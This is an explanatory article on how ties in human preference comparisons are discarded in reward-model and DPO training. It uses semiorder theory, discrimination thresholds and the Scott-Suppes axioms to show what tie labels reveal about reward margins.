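# Ties and indifference in human preference data: semiorders, discrimination thresholds and reward learning

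## How comparisons become a reward, and where ties drop out

Human preference data are records of people comparing things and choosing the one they like better. In language model training, these people, called annotators, usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use the records to steer the model towards responses that people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often cannot choose, and if the form allows it, they record a tie, which is a judgment that neither response is better, whatever the reason. A judgment that one response is better is called decisive. An annotator is indifferent when they have no preference between two options, and a tie may or may not mean that the annotator is indifferent.

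A person may be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet clearly prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Indifference is therefore not transitive, as equality is. Semiorder theory describes such judgments with a score for each option and a threshold below which people report no difference. The usual method of turning comparisons into a training signal includes neither the threshold nor ties. Following one pair of responses from the annotator's screen to the finished model shows why.

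### From the screen to a label

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, includes an example of two responses to compare. In February 2025, Lambert gave two leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Both poems describe a "bright and bold" goldfish in a bowl, but one rhymes throughout and the other rhymes more loosely. Many readers would find it hard to say which is better.

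Suppose an annotator sees the prompt with the two poems side by side and picks the rhyming one, A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Many forms collect more detail, such as how much better A is, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the answer to chosen and rejected before training. An annotator who slightly preferred A and another who found B unreadable therefore produce the same row.

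### From labels to a reward

The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers take a language model and add a small output layer that computes the reward from the model's internal state at the end of the response. The training data contain only comparisons between responses, not the correct reward for each one. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 relates the rewards to the comparisons.

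Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two poems and d = r(A) − r(B) for the reward margin. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that A wins as

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Three margins give a feel for the scale:

| Margin d | A wins | B wins | Loss if the annotator picks A |
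|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is −log σ(d), which training minimizes on average over all the rows in the dataset. For any one row, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a single judgment that picks a winner always pushes the two rewards further apart, however hesitant the annotator was. Opposing judgments are the main limit on the margin. If 73% of annotators pick A, the best-fitting margin is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The margin therefore measures how reliably people choose A, which is not quite the same as how much better A is. For example, two copies of the same poem could end up with a very large margin if one had a glaring typo, because almost everybody would pick the clean copy.

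The formula uses only the margin between two rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves every predicted probability the same, so the comparisons cannot determine the level of the rewards. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the level can also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer about tax law therefore does not mean that the poem is better. Scores for whole models have no fixed level either, so LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, has to choose one. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, its staff fix one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and express every other score relative to it.

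### From a reward to a policy

The reward model is a means to an end. Developers now use it to train the policy, which is the language model itself, considered as something that produces each possible response with some probability. They look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, normally a copy of the language model from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of π/π₀ over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without some such penalty, training can push the policy toward odd responses that get a high reward although no annotator would like them.

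This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two poems, that means

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp(d/β)

With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a response is the product of its word probabilities. But the formula also magnifies small errors in the margin. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a win probability of 0.52, close to a coin flip, yet it multiplies the odds by 2.7. If the poems are equally good, the factor should be 1, and the policy should keep the reference model's odds. In practice, training stops short of the exact solution, but the effect is in the same direction.

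Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It runs the solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

r(response) = β log [π(response)/π₀(response)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant is the undetermined level again, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a margin that the policy's own probabilities determine:

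d = β log [π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log [π(B)/π₀(B)]

The DPO loss is −log σ(d) with this margin as d, averaged over the dataset, where A is always the chosen response and B the rejected one. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π₀), which measures how much likelier the response is under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of poem A and halved that of poem B. The margin is then 0.14, and the policy, read as a reward model, gives A a 53% chance of winning.

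### Why a tie has no place in the model

The two win probabilities add up to one at every margin, so a tie has probability zero whatever the rewards are. At a margin of zero, each response has a one-half chance of winning, even if the two are identical copies of one poem. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded judgments most probable, so a dataset with even one tie cannot be fitted as it stands. DPO uses the same logistic function, so it also gives ties zero probability.

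Developers therefore have to deal with ties before the fitting starts, by discarding them, counting each as half a win for each side, or using a form that doesn't allow them. They routinely discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who trained with DPO on pairs where one response was clearly better and threw out pairs with similar responses. The statisticians Rao and Kupper had already objected in 1967 that a model without ties wastes part of "the information contained in the no-preference class".

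Reward learning loses the distinction between divided annotators and indifferent ones. Suppose fifty annotators firmly prefer the rhyming poem and fifty firmly prefer the other. The fitted margin is zero, which is a fair summary. If all one hundred see no difference, the margin should also be zero, but discarding the ties leaves no rows for this pair to keep it there. The reward model will still give each poem a score, based on what it learned from other pairs (for example, that annotators generally prefer rhyme). The two scores will almost never be equal, and the difference will affect the policy.

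The rest of the procedure does not require any of this. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that the expression for the DPO margin comes from the penalized objective and does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Another formula that turns margins into outcomes and allows for ties can therefore replace σ.

### What annotation forms let people record

Ties can be recorded only if the form lets annotators enter them. The strictest forms offer just two choices. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compares AI-written answers with real answers from an online platform, 100 annotators each judged 400 pairs on two questions: which answer seemed more human, and which they preferred. The form had no tie option, so all 80,000 judgments were binary. The study used them to evaluate models, not to train them.

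A graded scale can force a choice too. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is), with no zero. Annotators can also choose "neither response is valid". Zeros appear during processing, when the team averages the scores of the three annotators who agree most on a pair and rounds the result. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average to a third and become 0, although two of the three annotators preferred the second response. The team publishes these zeros but leaves them out of reward-model training. AI systems used in place of annotators can also be made to choose. The prompt template in *CARE* (2026) forbids ties and requires the AI judge to call one response "slightly better" when the two are very close.

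Other forms include an option for ties. Annotators for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) could answer Response A, Response B or Tie. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, when two responses have identical scores from an earlier round, annotators mark one as good, bad or the same relative to the other.

A single tie button doesn't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones, but some forms offer separate options. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "Tie" for two equally good responses and another option for pairs where both are bad or the annotator cannot judge. Arena also has a "both are bad" button. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied its use in 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August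 2024. Voters pressed it 17.1% of the time on average, and for the same pair the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties did not change. They suggest that voters press it when even the better answer falls below a personal standard, and that this standard rose. If that is right, a "both are bad" vote is about the absolute quality of the two responses. A reward defined only by differences between responses cannot represent this, even if it allows for ties.

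Finally, some comparisons use a graded scale with a middle option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses five points, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants came back after three days to repeat their judgments, and they preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a forced choice on a close pair may be little more consistent than a guess. NVIDIA's documentation for its comparison tool describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an option to mark both outputs as bad, and a way to skip the pair.

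People often record ties when they can. *TODO* (2024) reports 29.4% ties in a set of Arena conversations and 12.1% in a version of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with scores from GPT-4. Yet tie labels remain uncommon in human preference datasets. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests this is because a judgment of indifference seems to carry no useful information about the two responses.

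Arena's votes suggest the opposite. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared the tie rate of each pair of models with how lopsided the pair's decisive votes were, and found a correlation of −0.575, so evenly matched models tended to get more ties. A tie is therefore at least some evidence that two rewards are close. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't show how close they are, or whether people also choose a tie for other reasons. Ignoring ties is likely to hurt a reward model most among the best responses, where true margins are probably small and where a trained policy puts most of its probability.

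## Semiorders: indifference that does not chain

If every tie meant that two options were exactly equal, a long chain of ties could lead to a contradiction. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) gave the standard example, and Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) quotes the details. A coffee drinker prefers one cube of sugar to five and is given 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the last, so cup 400 contains five. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

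The economist Armstrong made a similar point with bread and cheese in 1939, before the coffee example, according to Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) in *Unit representation of semiorders I*. They compare such examples to the old puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

### The contradiction with a weak order

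Economic theory most often describes a person's preferences as a weak order, which is a ranking with ties. The person is indifferent between options on the same level of the ranking and prefers any option on a higher level to any on a lower one. Indifference is therefore transitive, because if A shares a level with B, and B with C, then A shares a level with C.

The coffee drinker cannot have preferences like that. Three premises lead to the contradiction:

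1. For every i from 0 to 399, the drinker is indifferent between cup i and cup i + 1.
2. Indifference is transitive.
3. The drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

By premise 1, the drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 1 and between cups 1 and 2, so by premise 2 the drinker is also indifferent between cups 0 and 2. Since the drinker is indifferent between cups 2 and 3, a second use of premise 2 extends the indifference to cups 0 and 3, and after 399 uses it extends to cups 0 and 400. But by premise 3 the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 400, and nobody can both prefer one option to another and be indifferent between them.

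We have to give up one of the premises. We can keep premise 3, because we chose the drinker for that preference. Giving up premise 1 would mean that somewhere along the row, the drinker can taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar. Jamison and Lau (1973) argue more generally, in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, that a weak order implies "virtually perfect discriminating power".

A defender of weak orders could plausibly reply that the drinker would show a slight preference over thousands of tastings, perhaps choosing the less sweet cup 50.1% of the time. But indifference would then mean an exact 50–50 split, and a single recorded tie would be very poor evidence of that. If indifference instead means that people taste two cups and report no difference, premise 1 is hard to deny, and premise 2 is the one to give up.

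### A score and a threshold

Luce's solution keeps the idea that each option has a score, but drops the assumption that people notice every difference in it. A semiorder is a strict preference relation that follows this rule:

x is preferred to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

Here u(x) is the score of option x, and δ, the discrimination threshold, is a fixed positive number. The person is indifferent when the two scores differ by δ or less. Setting δ to zero would give a weak order, in which only equal scores produce indifference.

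Suppose the drinker's score falls by 1 for each extra cube of sugar, and the threshold is half a cube (a made-up figure). The drinker is then indifferent between cup 0 and every cup up to cup 50, and prefers cup 0 to every cup from 51 onwards. Indifference does not chain across cups 0, 40 and 80. Cups 0 and 40 differ by 0.4, as do cups 40 and 80, so the drinker has no preference in either pair. But cups 0 and 80 differ by 0.8, so the drinker prefers cup 0.

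Multiplying all the scores and the threshold by the same positive number changes none of the judgments. Theorists therefore usually set δ to 1, which measures the score in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). They also have to choose whether an option is preferred when its score is higher by "more than δ" or by "at least δ". Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) explain in *Unit representation of semiorders II* that δ is the largest unnoticeable difference under "more than" and the smallest noticeable one under "at least". For a finite set of options, the same relations count as semiorders under either rule.

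### Two forbidden patterns

Nobody can observe the score directly. An experimenter has only a set of judgments, and needs to know whether any score and threshold could have produced them. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, gave three axioms that settle this, simplifying a longer set from Luce. With "beats" for strict preference, they are:

1. No option beats itself.
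2. If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
3. If A beats B and B beats C, then for any option D, A beats D or D beats C.

Strict preference is transitive under these axioms, even though indifference may not be. Suppose A beats B and B beats D. Different letters can stand for the same option, so we can replace C with B in axiom 2, which gives "A beats D or B beats B". Axiom 1 rules out "B beats B", so A beats D.

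Axiom 2 rules out a pattern called 2+2, in which two separate pairs each have a winner but every comparison across the pairs is a tie. Suppose an annotator prefers a rhyming poem (A) to the same poem without its last line (B), and a free-verse poem (C) to that poem without its last line (D), but records a tie whenever comparing a rhyming poem with a free-verse one. These choices violate axiom 2, which requires the annotator to prefer A to D or C to B. The ties probably occur because the two kinds of poem are hard to compare, and a threshold on a single score cannot describe that.

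Axiom 3 forbids the pattern 3+1, a chain of three options with a fourth that ties with all of them. Suppose A is a correct answer, B has one error and C is mostly wrong, and the annotator notices each difference. D is a long technical answer that the annotator cannot follow and always marks as a tie. A and C are more than two thresholds apart, because A is more than one threshold above B and B is more than one above C, so D cannot be within one threshold of both A and C. This pattern in real labels would suggest that some ties mean something other than a small difference.

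The axioms exclude only these two patterns. Each axiom names just two comparisons that must not both fail, but if both do fail, transitivity determines the others. Take the four poems, and suppose that A does not beat D and C does not beat B. If A beat C, then A would also beat D, because C beats D. The same reasoning rules out a winner in every other comparison across the pairs, so they must all be ties. It also works for 3+1.

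A score with a constant threshold cannot produce either pattern, and the proofs take a few lines. For 2+2, suppose that A beats B and C beats D, while A does not beat D and C does not beat B. Then

u(A) ≤ u(D) + δ < u(C) ≤ u(B) + δ < u(A)

The four steps hold, from left to right, because A does not beat D, C beats D, C does not beat B, and A beats B. Together they imply that u(A) is less than itself, which is impossible.

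For 3+1, suppose that A beats B and B beats C. Then

u(A) > u(B) + δ > u(C) + 2δ

so A and C are more than two thresholds apart. If D tied with both A and C, it would be within one threshold of each, and A and C could be at most two thresholds apart. This is a contradiction, whatever the result between D and B.

### From judgments back to scores

Every relation that comes from a score and a threshold therefore satisfies the axioms. Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. If a relation on such a set satisfies the three axioms, there is a score u such that x beats y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1. Luce had already connected semiorders to a utility theory in which the JND could vary with the level of utility. Scott and Suppes showed that a constant threshold is enough for any finite set.

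To construct the score, their proof first ranks the options by their results against all the others. Option x ranks at least as high as y if x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. The axioms guarantee that any two options can be ranked this way, and the ranking often separates options that tie with each other. Options with identical results share a score.

The construction assigns scores from the lowest option upwards, starting at 0. Options that tie with the lowest one get fractions below 1, such as 1/2, then 2/3. If the lowest option that a later option ties with has score a, and the next score down is b, the later option gets 1 plus a number between b and a. This puts it more than 1 above everything it beats and less than 1 above every lower option it ties with. The number between b and a moves closer to a as the construction goes on, so that the scores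 keep rising. An option that beats everything below it gets a score more than 1 above the last one.

Take five responses, where each one ties with its neighbours in quality and beats anything further down. The table gives the scores that this construction produces, along with an evenly spaced set that fits the same judgments:

| Response | Scott and Suppes's construction | Evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
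| Best | 2.97 | 2.4 |
| Second | 2.13 | 1.8 |
| Third | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, neighbours differ by less than 1 and all other pairs by more than 1. The theorem guarantees that a score exists, but the judgments do not determine the exact gaps between options.

Each axiom involves at most four options, so a researcher can check a relation four options at a time. If every group of four satisfies the axioms, the whole set does. Ten responses contain 210 such groups. Scott and Suppes showed that this method fails when people also compare differences, by judging whether A is further above B than C is above D. For any fixed group size, some sets of these judgments are consistent within every group, yet no assignment of scores fits them all. Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a crude version of such comparisons.

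Even the simpler check needs a judgment on all six pairs in each group of four responses. A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain these judgments or a chain of ties.

For infinite sets, the semiorder axioms alone don't guarantee that options can be given numerical scores with a fixed threshold, so extra conditions are needed. Marcone gives an example in *Interval Orders and Reverse Mathematics*. Each option in an endless sequence beats all those before it, and one more option beats the entire sequence. This satisfies the axioms, but each step up the sequence must raise the score by more than one threshold. The scores therefore grow without limit, and no number is high enough for the top option.

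For a semiorder on a countable set, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one extra condition is enough to guarantee a score: a chain of strict preferences must be finite if some option lies above all of it and another lies below all of it. Uncountable sets, such as all possible amounts of sugar, also need what the mathematicians Candeal and Induráin call separability. This requires a countable collection of options such that, whenever x beats y, the collection contains an option that x beats and that ranks at least as high as y, and also one that beats y and ranks no higher than x. On uncountable sets it also matters whether a strict preference means a score difference of "more than δ" or "at least δ", because some semiorders have a score under only one of these conventions.

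These problems do not arise for language models. The set of possible responses up to a given length is finite, so the theorem of Scott and Suppes applies.

### Weak orders, interval orders and cycles

Several other relations look similar to semiorders. A small example of each shows the difference:

| Relation | Example | Numbers that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | A and B tie, and both beat C | Scores 1, 1 and 0, threshold 0 |
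| Semiorder | A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C | Scores 1.2, 0.6 and 0, threshold 1 |
| Interval order | A beats B, B beats C, D ties with all three | Intervals 8–9, 5–6, 2–3 and, for D, 1–10 |
| Cyclic preference | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | None |

*Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (2017) defines weak orders as the partial orders that never contain three options where one beats another and the third ties with both. The patterns that semiorders exclude, 2+2 and 3+1, each contain this smaller pattern, so every weak order is also a semiorder. But not every semiorder is a weak order. The cups with 0, 40 and 80 hundredths of a cube of added sugar form a semiorder that is not a weak order, because cup 40 ties with both of the others although cup 0 beats cup 80.

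An interval order relaxes the semiorder by giving each option its own threshold. Option x beats y when u(x) > u(y) + δ(y). Each option can be pictured as an interval from u to u + δ. Two options tie if their intervals overlap, and otherwise the higher interval wins. Archaeological dating, one of the applications Marcone mentions, can produce the 3+1 pattern. Suppose an archaeologist can date three pots to three different decades of the same century, but can date a fourth only to that century. The order of the first three is clear, but the fourth might be older or younger than any of them because its date is so much less precise.

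When each item has its own threshold, the 2+2 proof above still works if δ(D) and δ(B) replace the two appearances of δ. The 3+1 proof fails because D's threshold may be large enough to reach both ends of the chain. Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, studied this more general kind of indifference. Marcone credits Fishburn and Mirkin with proving independently that a partial order is an interval order if and only if it contains no 2+2. Norbert Wiener had studied interval orders much earlier, under the name "relation of complete sequence". Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, also credits Wiener with introducing semiorders, though most writers credit Luce.

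A relation can still be a semiorder when thresholds differ between options. Marcone notes that, for finite sets, a relation is a semiorder if no option's interval lies strictly inside another's. If the threshold grows with the score, the higher-scoring of two options has an interval that starts and ends higher, so neither interval can contain the other. The judgments then form a semiorder, and some other score reproduces them with a constant threshold.

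Some classes of orders also lie between semiorders and interval orders. *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths* (2017) deals with orders whose intervals have lengths between 1 and some whole number k. If k is 2, one option can tie with every member of a chain of three, but not of a chain of four. The two middle members of a chain of four would have to fit inside the option's interval without touching, which requires a length of more than 2. The longest chain that ties with a single option therefore roughly indicates how unequal the thresholds are.

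In a semiorder, only indifference can fail to be transitive. Cyclic preferences, which people may also describe as "intransitive preferences", are a different problem because strict preference fails to be transitive. No score u can reproduce a cycle with any threshold, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three poems, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all nine votes gives the poems equal rewards, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each.

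Forcing people to choose can also produce cycles that reflect no cyclic preference. Scott and Suppes observed that when subjects must pick a winner for every pair, checking the data for a simple ranking means searching for "intransitive triads". But someone who sees no difference among three options and flips a coin for each pair will produce such a triad a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. With a tie option, they could have recorded three ties.

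### What a tie implies about reward

A scalar reward can describe an annotator who ties A with B and B with C but clearly prefers A to C. The theorem of Scott and Suppes shows that if the judgments satisfy the semiorder axioms, a scalar reward and a threshold reproduce every decisive judgment and every tie. Nontransitive indifference is therefore no reason to give up on a scalar reward. Neither is a 3+1 pattern, since a single score per response still works if each response has its own threshold. Persistent cycles or 2+2 patterns would be a better reason, because no score fits them with either kind of threshold.

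What does fail is the assumption that tied responses have equal rewards. Applied to the coffee, it turns 400 ties into 400 equations, which together make the reward of cup 0 equal to that of cup 400. The drinker's preference for cup 0 requires the opposite. No reward can satisfy both, however large the model or the dataset. Under a semiorder, the judgments place limits on the reward margin d instead:

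- A wins: d > δ
- Tie: −δ ≤ d ≤ δ
- B wins: d < −δ

A tie shows only that the true margin is smaller than the threshold, so the margin could be zero or nearly as large as the threshold.

The difference can have a large effect on a trained policy. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a reward margin of 0.5, and the penalty strength β is again 0.1. If two responses have equal rewards, the best policy leaves their relative odds unchanged. If one is a full threshold ahead, the best policy multiplies its odds over the other by e⁵, or about 148, even though the annotator records a tie in both cases.

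The semiorder model assumes a consistent judge with a sharp threshold. Real annotators change their minds about close pairs, and datasets combine people whose thresholds differ. One person may call two responses a tie while another prefers one of them, and no single threshold δ can fit both labels. A model of such labels has to give each outcome a probability that changes gradually with the margin.

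## What chains of coarse judgments reveal

An annotator who records a tie between two responses may still judge them differently against a third. Suppose A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. If the annotator applies one fixed discrimination threshold, A must score higher than B, because A is more than the threshold above C and B is not. With enough such comparisons, an annotator can rank responses that they cannot tell apart directly.

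### The order behind the ties

Call the third option, z, a comparator. Response x stands above y in the derived order if some comparator meets either of these conditions:

- x beats z, and y does not.
- z beats y, and z does not beat x.

Each condition implies that x has a higher score than y. With threshold δ, the first gives u(x) > u(z) + δ ≥ u(y), and the second gives u(x) ≥ u(z) − δ > u(y). The definition also covers direct wins. If x beats y, then y can serve as the comparator because it does not beat itself.

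Two comparators can therefore never disagree about x and y, since u(x) cannot be both higher and lower than u(y). The semiorder axioms imply this without scores, because any disagreement would contain a 2+2 or a 3+1 pattern. Options that no comparator separates have the same results against every option and share a level. Unlike tying, sharing a level is transitive, so the derived order is a weak order. Scott and Suppes used this ranking to construct their scores, and Bouyssou and Pirlot call it the trace of the semiorder.

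The argument holds only if the threshold is constant. In the earlier 3+1 example, the annotator prefers A to B and B to C, but ties a long technical answer, D, with all three. A beats B but ties with D, which implies that D ranks above B. But B beats C while D only ties with C, which implies that B ranks above D, so the derived order contradicts itself.

### Three tied responses and two references

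Suppose the threshold is 1 and three responses to a prompt have scores of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6. The annotator ties all three, because the largest difference is 0.6. Two weaker responses, with scores of 1.1 and 1.4, serve as references. The reference at 1.1 loses to the responses at 2.3 and 2.6 but ties with the one at 2.0. The reference at 1.4 loses only to the response at 2.6.

If the annotator compares all ten pairs, the result is three decisive judgments and seven ties. They are enough to rank all five responses, including the references:

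| Conclusion | Win | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 is above 2.3 | 2.6 beats 1.4 | 2.3 ties with 1.4 |
| 2.3 is above 2.0 | 2.3 beats 1.1 | 2.0 ties with 1.1 |
| 2.0 is above 1.4 | 2.6 beats 1.4 | 2.6 ties with 2.0 |
| 1.4 is above 1.1 | 2.3 beats 1.1 | 2.3 ties with 1.4 |

Every line requires both a win and a tie. The annotator's judgments separate 2.6 from 2.3 only because 2.6 beat the reference at 1.4 and 2.3 tied with it.

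Deleting the ties leaves three rows: 2.3 beats 1.1, 2.6 beats 1.1, and 2.6 beats 1.4. The response at 2.0 no longer appears in the data. The remaining rows also don't establish that 2.6 is above 2.3, because the missing row for 2.3 against 1.4 could mean that the annotator never saw that pair. The response at 2.6 has one more win than the response at 2.3, but it might have taken part in more comparisons.

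The damage comes from confusing a tied pair with a pair that nobody compared. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020), a paper on methods for sorting options into categories, notes that a semiorder and its strict part induce the same weak order. This means the wins alone determine the derived order, provided that every other pair is known to be a tie. A developer could delete the tie labels without losing information if they kept a list of all the compared pairs, but datasets that keep only a chosen and a rejected response don't include that list.

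### Why the best responses are harder to place

A comparator can separate two responses only if it is about one threshold away from them. For responses at 2.3 and 2.6, a comparator from 1.3 up to just under 1.6 loses to 2.6 and ties with 2.3, while one from just over 3.3 up to 3.6 beats 2.3 and ties with 2.6. Each range is as wide as the gap between the two responses. A much worse comparator loses to both, and one close to them ties with both.

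Middling responses can have comparators in both ranges, but if 2.6 is the best response available, the upper range is empty. The same is true of any pair within one threshold of the best, because no available response is good enough to beat either of them. The order of the top responses therefore depends entirely on comparisons with worse ones.

Suppose comparators are scattered at random along the scale, with an average of ten per threshold, and two responses differ by a tenth of a threshold. In the middle of the scale, an average of two comparators fall in the useful ranges, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. At the top, the average is one and the chance drops to about 63%. Raising it to 86% would take twice as many comparators one threshold below the top.

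*Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* ranks options separately by what they beat and by what beats them, and the two rankings need not agree. Among the coffee drinker's cups 0, 40 and 80, cups 0 and 40 tie in the ranking by losses because neither loses to anything, while cups 40 and 80 tie in the ranking by wins because neither beats anything. Separating all three cups takes both rankings. Near the top of any scale, options tie in the ranking by losses, so only their wins can separate them.

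The lowest responses have the opposite problem, since all the responses that are useful to compare them with rank higher. This matters less for training, because a trained policy rarely produces the lowest responses.

One-sided evidence also removes a check on the threshold itself. The contradiction over the technical answer D appeared because A beat B but not D. Without A, the annotator would prefer B to C and tie D with both, and the derived order would be B, D, C with no contradiction. That order could be wrong, since D might be better than B but hard to follow. For the best responses, there may be no better response to compare them with, so this kind of mistake could go undetected.

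In the worst case, there are no useful comparators. If a developer draws four responses from a strong model and all four lie within one threshold, the annotator records ties for all six pairs. The derived order then ranks all four equally, and asking the same consistent annotator again would not help.

### Counting thresholds as a distance

The derived order ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are. We can measure the distance between two options by counting thresholds, or just-noticeable differences (JNDs). We start at the lower option and find the highest option that still ties with it, which is exactly one threshold up if the set has options at every level. We repeat this from each new option until the upper option no longer beats the one we have reached.

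The coffee drinker prefers less sweet coffee and has a threshold of half a cube of sugar. The best cup that still ties with cup 400 is cup 350, the best that ties with cup 350 is cup 300, and so on. Cup 0 beats the seven cups in this series from cup 400 to cup 100, but ties with cup 50. Cup 0 is therefore more than seven thresholds better than cup 400, and at most eight.

Every score that fits the judgments with the same threshold gives the same count of whole thresholds between two options. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, call the score in Luce's model "almost unique" for this reason. In their example, x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two above z, so it makes sense to say that x is further above y than y is above z. An ordinary ranking without a threshold gives no such information, because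 any increasing transformation of its scores fits equally well.

What remains free is the spacing within a threshold. If a set has enough options, Argenziano and Gilboa explain, any two scores u and v that fit the same judgments are related by an increasing function f, with v = f(u) and

f(a + δ) = f(a) + δ

Within one threshold, f can stretch some differences and squeeze others in any way that preserves their order. It must then repeat the same pattern in every other threshold. The five responses from the earlier example show how much room this leaves. Keep the whole-number part of each score, and replace the remainder with its square or its square root:

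| Remainder | Reference | Reference | Response | Response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Squared | 1.01 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Square root | 1.32 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.77 |

All three sets of scores produce the same ten judgments. But the gap between the best two responses is equal to the next gap down in the first row, three times as large in the second, and less than half as large in the third. If a developer used these scores as rewards with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the middle response over the lowest by about 20, 2.5 and 240 respectively. A consistent judge's labels provide no basis for choosing among these figures.

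Bouyssou and Pirlot's construction shows why. They map every option to a "ghost" in a single reference class, order the ghosts, and give each one a remainder between 0 and 1. An option's score is its ghost's remainder plus the appropriate whole number. In the example, the remainders in order are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. A response beats a reference exactly when its remainder is larger, so the judgments depend on the order of the remainders and not on their size. The judgments do not fully determine the order of the ghosts either, and where they leave it open, Bouyssou and Pirlot choose it arbitrarily.

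A small dataset determines distances even less precisely. Suppose again that each of five responses ties with its neighbours and beats anything further down. The best beats the third, which beats the worst, so the best and worst are more than two thresholds apart. They are also at most four thresholds apart, because a chain of four ties connects them. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, measured in thresholds, fit these judgments and give a gap of exactly four. Other scores that fit give gaps as close to two as we like.

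A win sets a minimum distance between two responses' scores, while a tie sets a maximum. If no chain of ties connects two groups of responses, every response in one group beats every response in the other, and the gap between the groups can be arbitrarily large. Deleting ties from a dataset removes all the maximums. The remaining wins would still hold if every score were multiplied by a hundred, so they cannot show whether the best response is slightly or vastly better than the rest.

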